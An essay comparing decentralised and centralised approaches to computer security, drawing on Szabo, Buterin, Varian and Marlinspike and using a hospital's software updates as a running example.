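# Decentralised and Centralised Defence: Trusting One Authority or Relying on Checks Anyone Can Make

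## What it means to trust someone with your security

Computer security is the protection of machines and their data against theft, tampering and loss. Nobody manages it alone. A hospital that keeps patient records on computers depends on the company that wrote the software, the chip maker, whoever runs the data centre, and the suppliers of all of these. People who design secure systems disagree about what to do with that dependence. Some favour decentralised defence, meaning protection that still holds when any one party fails, lies or gives in to coercion. They want to remove or divide the dependence through mechanisms that outsiders can verify and no single party can subvert. Others favour centralised defence, meaning protection that depends on one organisation acting well and competently. They argue that a capable, accountable organisation defends people better than many weak parties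 can defend themselves.

Both camps talk about trust, but the word can hide a risk. In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001), the computer scientist Nick Szabo credited Alan Karp, Mark Miller and others with suggesting that security designers replace "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". When a vendor sends a hospital an update to its records software, saying that the hospital "trusts" the vendor sounds like praise, while saying that it "is vulnerable to" the vendor makes a reader ask how bad the damage could be. The change matters most for "trusted third party", the engineers' term for an outsider on whom a system's users must rely. The term sounds like a safeguard, but after the substitution it means a third party who can hurt those users. This is why Szabo, as part of a wider case against such dependence, called trusted third parties security holes.

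Szabo also saw that "vulnerable to" cannot always replace "trust". Someone who trusts a piece of armour because testers have fired at it many times has good evidence that it is safe, so "I am vulnerable to this armour" would reverse the meaning. This well-informed trust is nearly the opposite of trust in the designer's sense, which may rest on no evidence.

In *Trust-Based Security; Or, Trust Considered Harmful*, Singer and Bishop (2020) define trust in the technical sense as relying on someone whose performance you cannot, or do not, monitor or control. A hospital that could inspect an update but doesn't is as exposed as one that can't. A trusted party is therefore someone whose failure or misconduct can break your security. Singer and Bishop distinguish this from social trust, which grows out of reputation and past performance. Twenty years of good service may be an excellent reason to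 choose a vendor, but the hospital is still exposed if that vendor fails.

### Who operates, who can check, how many must fail

Arguments about centralisation often treat three separate questions as one: who operates the defence, who can check it, and how many parties must fail before it breaks. One company may operate a hospital's records system whose code thousands of strangers can read, while ten companies may jointly operate a system that nobody outside them can inspect. Verifiability means that people outside an organisation can check whether a system does what its makers claim. It doesn't determine who operates the system or how many parties must fail before it breaks.

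A system can also run on many machines and still be controlled by one authority. Suppose the vendor keeps copies of the hospital's records in data centres on four continents. A fire in one does little harm, but the same administrators hold the passwords to all four, so one bad command from them reaches every copy. Troncoso, Isaakidis and colleagues (2017), in *Systematizing Decentralization and Privacy*, would call this system distributed but not decentralised. They define a distributed system as one with many components that coordinate by exchanging messages and may answer to a single authority. It is decentralised if several authorities control different components and none of them is fully trusted by all the others. According to *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), "decentralization is about control and distribution is about place". Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum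 blockchain, likewise counts a system's computers separately from the people or organisations who control them, in an essay republished by FEE as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*.

In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, a paper for the engineers who write the internet's technical rules, Mark Nottingham observes that large cloud operators duplicate their equipment so that no single breakdown stops the service. But they still tend to run one codebase under one set of controls, and a mistake in either can spread everywhere. Duplication protects the service from a cut cable but not from its own operator.

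The location of data is also a poor guide to control because where data is stored is separate from who has the power to read or alter it, a distinction Crowcroft and Nakib draw in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Digital Public Infrastructures*. If the hospital encrypts its records and keeps the only keys, the company storing the records cannot read them, but it can still refuse to return them.

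There is still no agreed definition of decentralisation. Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) use federated learning as the running example in *Defining Decentralization*. In this way of training a machine-learning model, participants keep their own data and send only the results of local training to a central server. Much of the literature calls it decentralised because the data stay with the participants, yet every participant depends on that one server. Szeląg and colleagues argue that a claim of decentralisation has to name what it is measured against, such as ownership or authority. That seems right, and it resolves many disputes in which each side is describing a different feature of the same system.

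In an essay on trust models, available on HackerNoon as *Do Trust Models Deserve Their Title*, Buterin uses a notation for how many parties, out of the total, must behave as expected. Under "1 of 1", everything depends on a single actor. That actor is a single point of failure, meaning a component or organisation whose failure alone brings down the whole system. "N of N" is worse, because every party must behave as expected. "1 of N" is far better, because any one honest party is enough. "0 of N" means relying on no one else, as when users check a result for themselves.

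A system can depend on different numbers of trustworthy parties for different purposes. Szabo describes a chain of relays that passes messages along so that nobody can trace the sender. Only one relay has to be honest to keep the sender's identity private (1 of N), but all of them have to be working for the message to arrive (N of N).

### Five ways to fail

A trusted party can fail through malice, break-in, negligence, coercion or outage. People think of malice first, such as when a vendor's employee hides code in a software update to copy patient records.

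A vendor that suffers a break-in is a victim too, but that doesn't help the patients whose records it holds. *Oracle Health Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a cyberattack on a health-records supplier exposed the personal and medical information of almost 20 million people. An intruder can also get a vendor's data without attacking the vendor directly. *Electronic health record company says customer data stolen in breach* (Greig, 2026) reports that someone stole login credentials from a supplier to Veradigm, a records company that serves thousands of hospitals and doctors, and used them to download patients' personal data, including some Social Security numbers. Those patients' security depended on a firm that most of them had probably never heard of.

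A security provider can harm the people it protects through negligence, even when nobody is attacking them. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed an update to the software that protects its customers' computers. The update contained a programming error, and Windows computers around the world crashed. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. They probed hospital networks from outside, so they could see that services had stopped responding but not what happened on the wards.

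CrowdStrike's mistake caused an outage, and attacks can do the same. The University of New Mexico Health System sent ambulances elsewhere and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics after a cyber incident, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). Buterin distinguishes a liveness failure, in which people temporarily cannot do something they need to do, from a safety failure, in which something happens that the system was supposed to prevent. For a hospital, a liveness failure can be more urgent. A safety failure is harder to undo, because the hospital can restore a crashed records system but cannot make a stolen diagnosis private again.

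Singer and Bishop note that a good reputation protects least against coercion, because the party under pressure no longer chooses how to act. Troncoso and colleagues trace much of the interest in decentralised systems to such cases. The Church of Scientology closed down anon.penet.fi, an anonymous email service, and the US Department of Justice shut down the online currency e-Gold. A government might similarly order the hospital's vendor to ship an update that copies certain patients' files, and forbid the vendor to mention it.

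### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Three tools recur in almost every proposal for checking software. The first is a *hash*, a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, the smallest change gives a different one, and with a sound formula nobody can feasibly construct two files that share one. Two hospitals can therefore compare a few dozen characters to check whether they received the same update, but they cannot tell from a match whether the update is harmless.

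A *digital signature* ties a file to the holder of a private key. The vendor uses the key to compute the signature, normally from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature fits that file and no other. This proves that the file was signed with the vendor's key, but a thief who stole the key could have signed it, or an honest vendor could have signed a file containing a serious mistake.

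The hospital also has to know that the public key really is the vendor's. A *certificate authority* is an organisation that vouches for this by signing a certificate, a statement that links a key to a name. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities whose certificates they accept. The hospital therefore has to trust these authorities too, because a dishonest or careless one can help an impostor pass as the vendor.

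### One hospital, four arrangements

Once the hospital installs the vendor's update, the new program can read and change every patient's record. The table compares four ways to protect the hospital when such an update arrives.

| Arrangement | Who operates the defence | Who can check the update | Failures needed to let a harmful update in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trusted vendor | The vendor | The vendor's own staff | One |
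| One vendor whose work outsiders can check | The vendor | Anyone able and willing to look | One, though it stays hidden only while every checker misses it |
| Several parties who must agree | A vendor, a testing laboratory and a hospital association | Each of the three, before signing | Two, if the rule is two signatures out of three |
| The hospital defending itself | The hospital | The hospital's own staff | One |

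With **one trusted vendor**, the hospital's computers install any software that carries the vendor's valid signature. This check keeps impostors out, but a corrupt employee, a stolen signing key, a secret government order or a tired engineer's mistake can still harm the records. The vendor might notice the problem, while the hospital sees a program that appears to work.

A hospital may be able to see little of what its own devices do. *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, published in January 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a patient monitor whose built-in software contains a function that connects to a fixed internet address, registered to a university with no evident role in making the device. The function copies any files stored there over the monitor's own without checking a signature or recording what it replaced, so the hospital cannot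 know what software the monitor is running. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-0626*, an entry in a catalogue of software flaws, this happens when someone tries to update the device from its own menu. CISA's researchers also tested the monitor on a simulated network, with sensors attached and an invented patient entered. As soon as the monitor started up, it began streaming that patient's data to the same address.

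It remains unclear whether anyone intended harm. CISA thought the function was very unlikely to be an ordinary update mechanism, but it only saw the device try to make contact, and US regulators knew of no injuries. The hospital was equally exposed whether or not harm was intended. Contec's later patch turned off the network connection at start-up but left in place the suspect function, which turns the connection back on. The episode is good evidence for outside scrutiny, since an outside researcher noticed the odd traffic. However, it took a well-staffed central agency to confirm the finding.

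A single vendor whose work outsiders can check would publish its source code and the hash of each release, perhaps in a public log that nobody can quietly edit. The vendor can still harm the records, because hospitals may install a bad update before anyone has read it, but any competent outsider might notice the problem. Buterin points out that people who run software already count on there being enough readers for someone to catch a bug. This only works if somebody does read the code. Singer and Bishop add that checking spreads reliance without ending it, since the hospital now depends on the checkers and their tools, which usually go unchecked. Published code also doesn't help if the vendor stores the records and a thief copies them from its servers.

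Where **several parties must agree**, the hospital's computers refuse any update that lacks two of three signatures. This is a threshold scheme, in which at least k of n parties must act together (here, 2 of 3). In the Nakamoto Institute's *Distributing Authorities and Verifying Their Claims*, Szabo compares such schemes with the way large firms split sales, deliveries and receipts among different people, so that fraud requires a conspiracy. One corrupt signer can no longer harm the records alone, but two can, as can a single flawed testing tool that misleads two honest signers. A signer who examines the update and declines to sign is the most likely to notice a problem, so one who approves everything unread adds no protection. If two signers are offline, an urgent repair has to wait. Nottingham also warns that attempts to decentralise often just move the centre somewhere else, which here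 could be to whoever picks the three signers.

A hospital that defends itself writes its own records software, or at least inspects, builds and tests every change, so a vendor's bad update can no longer reach its patients. Its own administrators can still harm the records, as can anyone who breaks into its network, and only its technical staff would notice, if it can afford any with the skill. In Buterin's notation, the hospital is close to 0 of N, though it still has to buy its chips from a supplier. Its patients cannot inspect its computers, so they are at 1 of 1, with the hospital as the trusted party. A country with two thousand such hospitals would have no single point of failure, but each patient's hospital would be one for that patient. Nottingham's warning also applies: decentralised systems may expose more weaknesses in total and react more slowly to a problem they all share.

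## The case for not depending on any one party

People who favour decentralised defence don't need to believe that vendors or governments are wicked. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Anyone whose failure can break your security may one day fail.
2. A designer who assumes that this party will behave well has not made the risk any smaller.
3. Nobody can know who will control a powerful organisation in twenty years, or what those people will want.
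4. Designers can often build systems that need such a party less, or that spread its job among several.

Designers should therefore avoid depending on any one party wherever practical, and should treat any trusted party that remains as a known weakness. Hardly anyone disputes that organisations fail. People disagree about whether the alternatives are practical and whether they fail less often.

### Szabo's advice to designers

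A security protocol is a set of rules that computers follow when they deal with each other. Its designers often face a problem that mathematics alone doesn't solve, such as how two strangers can know that each other's keys are genuine. The easy option is to hand the problem to a trusted third party. Szabo objects that this doesn't solve it, because someone must still set up an organisation, hire honest staff and keep intruders out, and the design covers none of this work.

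He had learned this from helping to build a certificate authority. Verisign, then the most popular authority, charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the encryption software itself added only a few dollars to the price of a program. Applying for certificates also took far longer than configuring the software, and an authority that everyone has to accept can decide who may use the system. Websites can now get certificates free, so his prices are out of date, but his explanation for them holds up better. Copying software costs almost nothing, while an organisation has to keep paying people to guard and check things.

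Szabo wants designers to begin by listing every party the design relies on, what each one must do, what it would cost to run and what would happen if it failed. They should then shape the protocol to make those costs and risks as small as possible, even if it becomes slower or more complicated. Designers usually do the reverse, looking for the most elegant protocol and then assuming whatever trusted parties it needs. Sometimes mathematics can replace a trusted party altogether. More often, he thinks, the result will be one or more simpler trusted parties plus some mathematics, which he still counts as a big win.

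Some security gaps may not be worth closing. When two machines first connect over SSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, an attacker between them could pose as each to the other. SSH's designers left this gap open instead of requiring certificates. Szabo knew of no case where someone had used it to breach an SSH user's privacy. This is weak evidence, since the victim of a good impersonation may never find out, but he is right that a permanent organisation to issue certificates can be a greater burden than the attack it prevents.

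He accepts that "all security protocols have security holes", because no protocol is completely free of the assumption that some party can be trusted. He also speaks well of some trusted parties. Visa and the product-testing company Underwriters Laboratories let strangers do business with each other, and a third party that deserves its reputation saves its customers a lot of research. But these institutions took a long time to develop and rarely adapt to a very different kind of work. Since new ones are expensive to build, a new protocol should need as few of them as possible.

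### Removing, dividing and inspecting

People use "decentralisation" for three remedies, and Szabo discusses them all. A designer can remove the trusted party, divide its power among several parties, or leave it in place and let outsiders inspect its work.

Removing the trusted party from a digital system lets people own things without relying on a particular party, as they do with ordinary possessions. The buyer of a gold ring can test the gold and never deal with the jeweller again. Szabo notes that people resent finding out later that something they own depends on a stranger, as might happen with a patient monitor that contacts an unknown address. Cryptocurrency owners hold a private key instead of a bank account, so they do not depend on a bank, but no bank can help them if they lose the key. "Social recovery" addresses this by letting the owner name several people or devices that can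 together restore access. This brings back trusted parties, although none of them can take the money alone.

Dividing power can protect secrets as well as decisions. In a multiparty computation, several parties work out an answer from their combined data without showing their own data to anyone. Suppose three hospitals want to know their total number of cases of an infection, but none will reveal its own number. Each splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other hospitals. Each hospital then adds up the pieces it holds and announces only that sum.

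| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Secret number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From hospital A | 40 | −35 | 7 | 12 |
| From hospital B | −8 | 50 | −12 | 30 |
| From hospital C | 21 | 3 | −15 | 9 |
| Announced sum | 53 | 18 | −20 | |

The announced sums add up to 51, the true total, and the hospitals found it without a trusted agency to collect their figures. Real systems draw the pieces from a fixed range of numbers that wraps around like a clock, so that a single piece reveals nothing about the figure it came from. But if A and B work together, they can subtract their own numbers from 51 and learn C's. Designers can choose how many parties would have to collude to break a scheme, but they can't make collusion impossible.

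A threshold scheme can also protect a record against tampering by having several computers each keep a copy and vote on every change. But voting doesn't by itself prove the record is safe. Szabo mentions Mojo Nation, an early file-sharing system that required four votes out of eight, and says nobody had shown it could withstand that many dishonest computers.

**Inspecting** leaves the trusted party in charge but makes its misconduct easier to catch. Szabo was especially hopeful about remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about which software a distant computer is running. If that software's source code is public, customers can check what the computer will do with their data. The computer scientist Hal Finney used this method to build a digital token that ran on a secure circuit board. Its users still had to trust the board's manufacturer, but the manufacturer didn't run the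 server, so a dishonest operator could no longer cheat them just by changing the program.

The right safeguard depends on the threat. If a hospital is worried about a careless vendor, inspection by outsiders may be enough, because the vendor will probably fix the problems they find. But a vendor under secret government orders may not be free to fix them, so a hospital worried about that needs an arrangement in which the vendor cannot act alone.

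### Buterin's argument about power

Szabo is mainly concerned with the burden trusted parties place on the users of a protocol. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) makes a broader argument about who holds power in a society. He proposes speeding up technology that protects people without giving more power to a central authority. He calls the programme d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" means choosing which technologies to speed up instead of speeding up all of them.

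He starts by observing that a central authority can itself be the danger. Too many plans to save the world, he thinks, give a small group extreme and secret power and hope that it acts wisely. A recent example was the AI company OpenAI, whose board had just tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and refused to explain why until employees threatened to leave en masse. He also thinks that bad rulers are becoming harder to escape. Large empires used to leave people some freedom because officials couldn't watch everyone, and computers may remove that limit. In a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he described how the Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, use cameras and face recognition to identify the people who came, and knock on their doors days or months later.

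He then argues that free societies do best where defence is easy. Mountains protected Switzerland and water protected sea powers such as Britain, whereas people on the open steppes of Eurasia had to conquer or be conquered. When attack is easy, frightened people accept a strong protector, who may never give the power back. Something similar happened on a small scale with email, where spam is so hard to keep out that few people can run their own mail server and most now rely on a handful of large providers.

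The email case is convincing, but the historical evidence is thin. A few well-chosen countries can't establish a general law, and defensive technology has often protected tyrants. A castle protects the lord inside but does little for the peasants he taxes. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, recognises this and says he wants defence like Switzerland's, not like that of medieval lords. Easy defence therefore isn't enough for freedom, which also depends largely on who controls the defences. A commenter on *the technology of liberalism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that the strong can always find some way to hurt the weak, so what matters is whether the weak can hurt them back.

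Tools should protect people without assuming that the right people are in charge. Someone who develops a weapon for a country they admire is betting on that country's future governments as well as its present one. A speaker on 80,000 Hours described this as a gamble and suggested imagining a major government picked at random in control of the world, rather than your own. An air filter or a well-encrypted phone is much less of a gamble, because it does little for anyone who wants to dominate other people.

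### What happens if one part is missing

Buterin explains why he wants defence, decentralisation and acceleration together by considering what would happen without each one. People who want decentralised technology but don't care whether it favours defence may avoid a dictatorship by the group they fear most. But they still end up in a world where attack is easy, with a constant risk of catastrophe or of a "protector" who takes over permanently.

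People who want defence and acceleration but would drop decentralisation are closest to the defenders of a strong centre. In the extreme version of this position that he quotes, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. He also sees milder versions, such as companies that resist public scrutiny of food and vaccines. He objects that the centre is often the source of the risk, and cites Covid as evidence. He says that research funded by several major governments may have caused the pandemic, that the World Health Organization (WHO) failed for years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and that coercive distancing rules and vaccine mandates produced a political backlash that could last for decades.

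People dispute many of his claims. Scientists still disagree about where the virus came from, which is presumably why he writes "may". How late the WHO was depends on which of its statements counts as an acknowledgement, and it is hard to separate anger at the mandates from everything else that angered people in those years. Even if he is right on every count, he has shown that central bodies make serious mistakes, but not that a decentralised response would have made fewer. He also told 80,000 Hours that the vaccine programmes were a huge success, and he wants governments to spend up to $5 billion on measures such as cleaner indoor air.

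Finally, some people would defend themselves by slowing technology down. Buterin replies that growth has done humanity enormous good, so delay does harm, and that whoever cheats on an agreement to slow down gets ahead. He grants that restraint sometimes works, as it has so far in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't expect it to work forever.

Buterin thinks many people would choose delay over a monopoly. In nine polls on social media, he asked whether people would rather have one group control advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everyone wait ten years. The majority chose to wait in every poll, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. Nielsen (2023), a researcher at the Astera Institute, pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin's followers tend to be people who want alternatives to state-run money.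 Their answers are weak evidence of what the general public would choose.

### Security that both sides can see

Buterin's best argument for openness, from a September 2025 essay on openness and verifiability, is that a closed product can't give people who distrust each other *common knowledge* of its security, even if it is perfectly secure. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Buterin illustrates the point with aviation, voting and breathalysers.

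Aviation shows that closed engineering can earn people's trust. Passengers can't read an airliner's software, yet most of them board calmly. They are right to, because the manufacturer and the airline also want the plane to land safely, and a crash is very hard to hide.

Suppose a government buys voting machines from a company that keeps its code secret. The machines count perfectly and the governing party wins. The company's engineers may know that the count was honest, but the opposition has to take their word for it, and even a government that knows the truth can't prove it. An election is supposed to persuade the losers that they lost as well as count the votes correctly, and these machines do only the second. The same problem arises in court with breathalysers. The police choose the device and a driver can lose their licence because of its reading, but if the software is secret, the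 driver's own expert can't check it for mistakes.

The opposition in an election may not trust an inspector whom the government appointed, so each side has to be able to send its own. Most voters can't read code, so they will still depend on experts, but they can choose experts from their own side. One company could still run the whole election, as long as its opponents could check the result.

The argument also applies between countries. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that many governments ban American technology partly because they fear that the United States will use it to spy on them. Even if an American company offered a flawless closed product, a foreign ministry could still have no good reason to buy it. This point seems to me to be missing from most arguments about whether closed or open products have fewer bugs. Even if both had equally few, the closed product could not be used to settle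 a dispute.

### The Trustless Manifesto

In November 2025 Buterin and his co-authors published the "Trustless Manifesto", which applies these standards to Ethereum. A blockchain such as Ethereum is a shared record that many computers keep and check, so in principle its users don't have to take anyone's word for what it contains. According to Blockworks' *Ethereum’s ‘Trustless Manifesto’ and the return to first principles*, Buterin and his co-authors fear that these users are coming to depend again on a shrinking number of intermediaries. Many people's wallet software gets its view of the blockchain from someone else's server, and cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum often rely on an operator who decides the order of transactions. These services are convenient, but each adds a party who could shut users out or mislead them. The manifesto treats efficiency and ease of use as superficial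 if the underlying design still requires trust.

A week later, in the talk *Why Trustlessness Now?* (Buterin, 2025), he discussed how easily trustlessness can erode. The Ethereum Foundation, which coordinates work on Ethereum, has set itself a "walkaway test", which requires that Ethereum keep working and developing even if the Foundation and today's main developers disappeared. Few commercial products would pass this test.

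No system can be literally "trustless", because, as Szabo concedes, every protocol has some trusted party in it. The term makes more sense as a goal to work towards. The manifesto also weakens its own case, because if intermediaries can win over the users of a system designed to avoid them, a busy hospital will probably give in sooner. Buterin admits that decentralisation takes constant work. At one time more than 70% of the computers that maintain Ethereum's record ran the same program, Prysm, and it took a deliberate campaign to bring the share below 45%.

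### Objections to d/acc

D/acc relies on people choosing to build protective tools and leaving profitable, dangerous ones alone. That might work while its founder is around to praise the right projects, but it is less clear why it would still work in fifty years, when a company that ignores the rule could beat one that follows it. Buterin has already met a version of this problem. He told 80,000 Hours that when he publishes a vision, the result is often about 10% new behaviour and 90% new description of what people around Ethereum were already doing. He added that every ideology has this trouble and that good ideas need "teeth", which is fair but leaves open who would supply them.

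A year later, Buterin suggested a partial answer, which was to make the owners or operators of equipment legally liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to do catastrophic harm. A hospital or cloud company would then have a strong reason to secure its machines, without any authority telling it how. Legislatures and courts would still have to enforce the rule, so the culture he wants would depend on central institutions.

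Safety is also hard to fund because it is a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little. Nielsen asks how d/acc would change this, and notes that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin agrees that avoiding central control rules out many ordinary business models. He proposes "deep funding", in which jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to some outcome and AI models compete to predict the judgements the jurors had no time to make. The models that agree best with the jurors determine how the money is divided. He acknowledges that some earlier schemes turned into popularity contests.

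Nielsen also doubts that open software frees many people. His browser is open source, so in principle he can change it, but in practice he is "stuck with what I'm given", as nearly everyone is. He allows that better AI might give people back some of this control, though describing exactly what you want from a program is itself a skill. This is a good objection to the claim that openness gives everybody power over their tools. It is a weaker objection to the case for inspection, because one capable reader who finds a backdoor can warn millions of people who would never have looked.

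It also isn't obvious which tools count as defensive. Nielsen notes that many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. Buterin accepts that there will be borderline cases but thinks the principle still holds. A harder problem is that a tool can defend people well and still be centralised. Buterin praises Starlink, the satellite internet service, for keeping Ukraine connected during the war, and it protects its users against cut cables. But a single company runs it, so its users are at 1 of 1 in his notation. Similarly, solar panels can free a village from the electricity grid, but the village still depends on others to make the panels.

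The criticism Buterin found most compelling, from people who work on AI safety, was that defensive technology may take decades to build while dangerous AI could arrive within a few years. He told 80,000 Hours that he puts some probability on five years, some on fifty and some on five hundred, so work on all of these timescales is worthwhile. By 2025 he also supported liability rules, with a temporary worldwide cut in computing power as a stronger fallback. Having plenty of time would not remove Nielsen's deepest worry, which is that someone may discover a weapon that is easy to make and powerful enough to threaten civilisation. He doubts that anything except not knowing the recipe could protect us from it.

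## The case for a capable central defender

People who want a strong central defender can accept that organisations fail. They point out that defence divided among many parties can fail in its own ways. Small defenders may spend too little on protecting one another, change too slowly, have nobody to turn to when something breaks, or be unable to stop an attacker who only has to succeed once. Four people make these arguments, and none of them thinks that everyone should simply trust one company.

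### Waiting for someone else to pay

Security is often shared. If ten clinics use one network, a virus that infects one can spread to the rest, so a clinic that cleans up its own computers also protects its neighbours. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian (2004) asks how much people will do to protect a shared system if each considers only their own interests. He builds on 1983 work by fellow economist Jack Hirshleifer and compares the defenders to people building walls around a city. In the *total effort* case, there is one wall, whose strength depends on everyone's combined work. In the *weakest link* case, the wall varies in height and only its lowest point matters, so security depends on whoever does least. In the *best shot* case, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

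Suppose a unit of effort, say a day of a technician's time, costs the clinic that provides it 3 and saves each of the ten clinics on the network 1. Together the clinics would save 10 for a cost of 3, but the clinic doing the work would save only 1, so it doesn't provide the unit. The table shows a single clinic's net gain or loss if each clinic can provide one unit.

| Clinics that do the work | Result for a clinic that does it | Result for a clinic that doesn't |
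|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | −2 | 1 |
| Nine | 6 | 9 |
| All ten | 7 | – |

A clinic is better off by 2 if it leaves the work to the others, whatever they do. If all ten do this, each ends up with 0 instead of the 7 it could have had.

This is a total-effort case, and Varian proves that voluntary effort then always falls short of what is best for the group. Let P(x) be the chance that the network stays safe when total effort is x, and P′(x) the extra safety from a little more effort, which shrinks as x grows. Suppose a safe network is worth v to each of n clinics and a unit of effort costs c. A clinic that considers only its own benefit stops adding effort when v × P′(x) = c. The group would benefit from more effort until n × v × P′(x) = c, which happens at a higher x. Adding identical clinics doesn't change the total effort they make, but it raises the total that would be best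 for the group, so the shortfall grows with the network.

When the members differ, the one that gains the most for its money does all the work. The others free ride, enjoying the protection without paying for it. A large hospital that saved 4 from each unit would pay the 3 by itself, and the clinics would pay nothing. But the whole network would then depend on one hospital's budget, so its defence would hardly be decentralised. The hospital may also be the wrong member to do the work, if a clinic with a better technician could do it for less.

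Small defenders do better on their own in the weakest-link case, where a unit of effort helps only if all ten clinics provide it. At the prices above they would spend 30 to save 10, so they are right to do nothing. If the saving were 5 for each clinic, each would pay 3 as long as the others did too. Varian shows that identical members can reach the planner's outcome on their own, although they can also get stuck at a lower level where nobody moves first. A centre might then only need to publish a standard and reassure each clinic that the others are meeting it. This works less well when members differ, because the one with the least to gain for its money sets the level for everybody, and a bigger network is more likely to contain a clinic that gains very little.

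People free ride when defence depends on the best single effort ("best shot"), just as they do when it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts ("total effort"). Looking for flaws in widely used software is roughly a best-shot task, since one good reader can warn everyone. This is a problem for people who rely on outsiders to inspect code, because each outsider can hope that another is reading it.

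Still, Varian's argument supports a central rule-maker much more than a central operator. Where security depends on total effort, he would fine the party who could have prevented the failure most cheaply, by an amount equal to everyone else's losses. A unit of effort would then save that clinic 10 instead of 1, so it would willingly pay 3 for it. Where security depends on the weakest link, he wants courts to set a level of due care and hold liable only those who fall below it. Both rules need an authority that can find out who did what and make them pay, and he warns that compensation could tempt victims to exaggerate their losses or even to seek them. But the clinics would still run their own security. His argument also fits well with Buterin's proposal to make the owners of hacked equipment liable.

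Defenders also have to decide where to put their effort. *Decentralized Defence of a (Directed) Network Structure* (2019) models a network whose members receive goods from producers along one-way routes through other members. Each member has a fixed amount of defence, which it can use on itself or on others, and an attack destroys one member. If an intelligent attacker picks the member whose loss would most disrupt the flow of goods, members acting separately can, under certain conditions, place their defences exactly as a central planner would. If the attack is random, their choices will probably differ from the planner's.

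This may be surprising, because a clever enemy is usually seen as a reason for central command. A plausible explanation is that a clever attacker targets a member many others depend on, so they all have a selfish reason to protect it. A random failure could hit anyone, so members guard themselves and their own suppliers and neglect those further down the line. The result favours decentralised defence against targeted attacks, but it doesn't answer Varian, because members with a fixed amount of defence can't free ride by buying less. Many ordinary problems, such as broken equipment and viruses that infect whatever they find, are also closer to the random case.

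### Changing something that nobody controls

Attackers keep finding new methods, so a defence has to change as well, and a system is hard to change when nobody is in charge of it. Marlinspike (2016), in *Reflections*, used this argument to defend his decision not to federate Signal, the encrypted messaging app whose development he led. In a *federated* service, such as email, many organisations run their own servers, which pass messages to one another using a shared protocol. Signal's users all depend on one organisation's servers.

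The people behind Matrix, a project to connect separate messaging services, had hoped Marlinspike would decide otherwise. According to *on privacy versus freedom* (2020), they had adopted Signal's encryption method partly to improve their chances of connecting with other apps that used it. They asked him to consider connecting Signal to Matrix, but he politely declined and published his reasons a few months later.

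His best example is end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Email still didn't have it as standard, and he doubted it ever would, because thousands of independent providers and programs would have to adopt it. WhatsApp, which one company controls, gave it to over a billion people with a single software update. Extensions to a federated protocol don't help much unless everybody installs them. He describes how XMPP, an older messaging protocol, accumulated a confusing set of optional features, so that one person's choice of program limited what all their contacts could do, which is an example of what Varian calls a weakest link.

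Marlinspike admits that a centre can roll out harmful changes as easily as good ones, and that federation gives people more say over which changes they accept. Central control allowed the faulty CrowdStrike update to spread quickly, just as it had WhatsApp's encryption. He offers two safeguards. If the server software is open source, people who dislike a change can set up a rival service. Because messaging apps identify people by phone number, users can also move to another network and find their friends through their existing address book. Leaving an email provider can be harder, because it means changing address.

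The WhatsApp example is impressive, but I think it proves less than he wants it to. It shows how fast a central operator can improve security when it chooses to, but a company with different priorities could have removed the encryption just as fast. Matrix is a partial counterexample, since it is a federated network that added end-to-end encryption, but that doesn't settle whether such a network can keep up with a centralised competitor, which was his claim. The safeguards are also weaker than they sound, because a rival service needs money and staff as well as code, and a family that has used one app for ten years will not all switch at once.

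Six years later he tested whether newer technology had solved the problem. *My first impressions of web3* (Marlinspike, 2022) describes two applications he built for "web3", a loose name for attempts to rebuild online services on blockchains. Neither could read the blockchain directly, because a phone or browser can't realistically hold a copy of it. Nearly all web3 applications instead relied on one of two companies, Infura or Alchemy, for the blockchain's contents. The applications didn't check the companies' answers, which didn't even carry a signature that could later prove a company had lied.

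Marlinspike also created an NFT, a blockchain token meant to represent ownership of something, in this case a picture. The token contained only a web address for the picture, with no hash to check the picture against. He set up his server to show different images to different viewers, so buyers saw art on the marketplace and a pile of excrement in their own wallets. After a few days OpenSea, a large marketplace, removed the listing without explanation, and the token also disappeared from his wallet. It was still on the blockchain, but the wallet program got its list of tokens from OpenSea.

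He says this happens because people do not want to run their own servers and never will. Companies offer to do it for them and add features faster than the protocol changes, so users end up with what he calls "the worst of both worlds", a centralised system that is still hard to change. Supporters told him that it was early days, but he thought this made things worse, because the technology had been centralised from the beginning and most users neither knew nor cared.

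According to Fortune (2022), Buterin replied that Marlinspike was right about the current state of things but was missing where they were going. Nearly four years later, when Buterin and his co-authors published the "Trustless Manifesto", they were still complaining that people's wallets rely on someone else's servers. So far, Marlinspike's description has held up better than Buterin's forecast.

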